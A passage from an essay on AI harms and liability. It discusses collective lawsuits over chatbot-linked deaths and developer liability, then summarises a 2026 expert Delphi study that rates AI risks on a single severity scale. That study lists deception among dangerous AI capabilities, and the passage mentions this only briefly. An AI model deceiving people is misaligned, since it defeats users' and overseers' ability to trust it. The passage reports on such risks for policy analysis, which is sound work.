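If each family sued separately with only this evidence, they would all lose, and the company would pay nothing for 600 deaths. In a collective case, a court could award each family 40 percent of the usual damages, which would cost the company as much as paying full damages for 600 victims.

This solution depends on a fair comparison. People who confide in a chatbot may already be at higher risk than others, in which case the estimate of 900 would be too low. Some families would also receive money for deaths the chatbot did not cause, and others would receive less than half of what they had lost. American courts have often hesitated to rely on statistics in this way.

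When millions of people use the same AI model, a single faulty update can be the common cause of their injuries, which makes a collective case easier. But a chatbot answers each person differently, so the company can argue that the claims have too little in common for one trial.

Lawmakers can make such cases easier to bring. They can hold a model's developer liable instead of the many businesses that use the model, since the developer's choices are common to everyone affected. They can also make releasing a system with a particular defect unlawful in itself, so that plaintiffs don't have to prove what each conversation caused. The second approach might make developers pay for defects that harmed nobody.

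The RAISE Act gives private individuals no right to sue over violations, so families have to rely on other laws. Lawsuits come after the harm, which makes them a poor remedy for any disaster that the courts might not survive.

### Rating both kinds of harm on one scale

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks on a single scale of severity. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds and can revise their own. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5).

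The scale has no single-incident rule. Harm is substantial if there are 1 to 99 casualties and severe if there are more, up to a million deaths. The hospital case would be substantial and the chatbot case severe, which reverses their order under SB 53. A catastrophe on this scale means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable damage to, for example, democracy or privacy. The scale's threshold for deaths is about 20,000 times as high as California's, so people who agree that an AI system could cause a "catastrophe" may be thinking of very different events.

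Assuming no new precautions, the experts gave dangerous capabilities, which include deception, weapons development and hacking, an average severity of 3.49. They gave false or misleading information 3.44. That category covers AI systems that inadvertently mislead people, which is fairly close to a chatbot giving bad advice. The experts apparently regarded a typical diffuse harm as almost as severe as the capabilities that safety laws focus on.

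The two risks differ more in their estimated chance of catastrophe than in their average scores. The experts put that chance at 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities and 12.8 percent for false information. This difference is somewhat uncertain because the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap and experts rated only risks within their own expertise.

An aggregationist should not infer from the similar averages that the expected harms are similar, because each level of the scale covers far larger harms than the one below. A disaster certain to kill 1,000 people would score 4. A disaster with an even chance of killing 50 people or 10 million would also average 4, since those outcomes score 3 and 5, but its expected toll would be about five million deaths.

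Saeri and colleagues also have doubts about the scale, which puts a permanent authoritarian regime at the same level as a million deaths. They suggest it might be closer to 100 million deaths. They warn that people may find it easier to imagine security disasters reaching the top level than gradual changes in society, which would lead them to underrate diffuse harms. The probabilities may also be too high overall, because specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do.

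The experts also chose the three risks that worried them most from the full list of 24. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use, the category closest to dependence on a chatbot, ranked eighth by this measure but 20th for severity. Saeri and colleagues think this may be because some risks seem more striking to people outside the field, or because the experts care about something the scale does not fully capture. If the second explanation is right, even a scale designed to include both kinds of harm may undercount diffuse harms.
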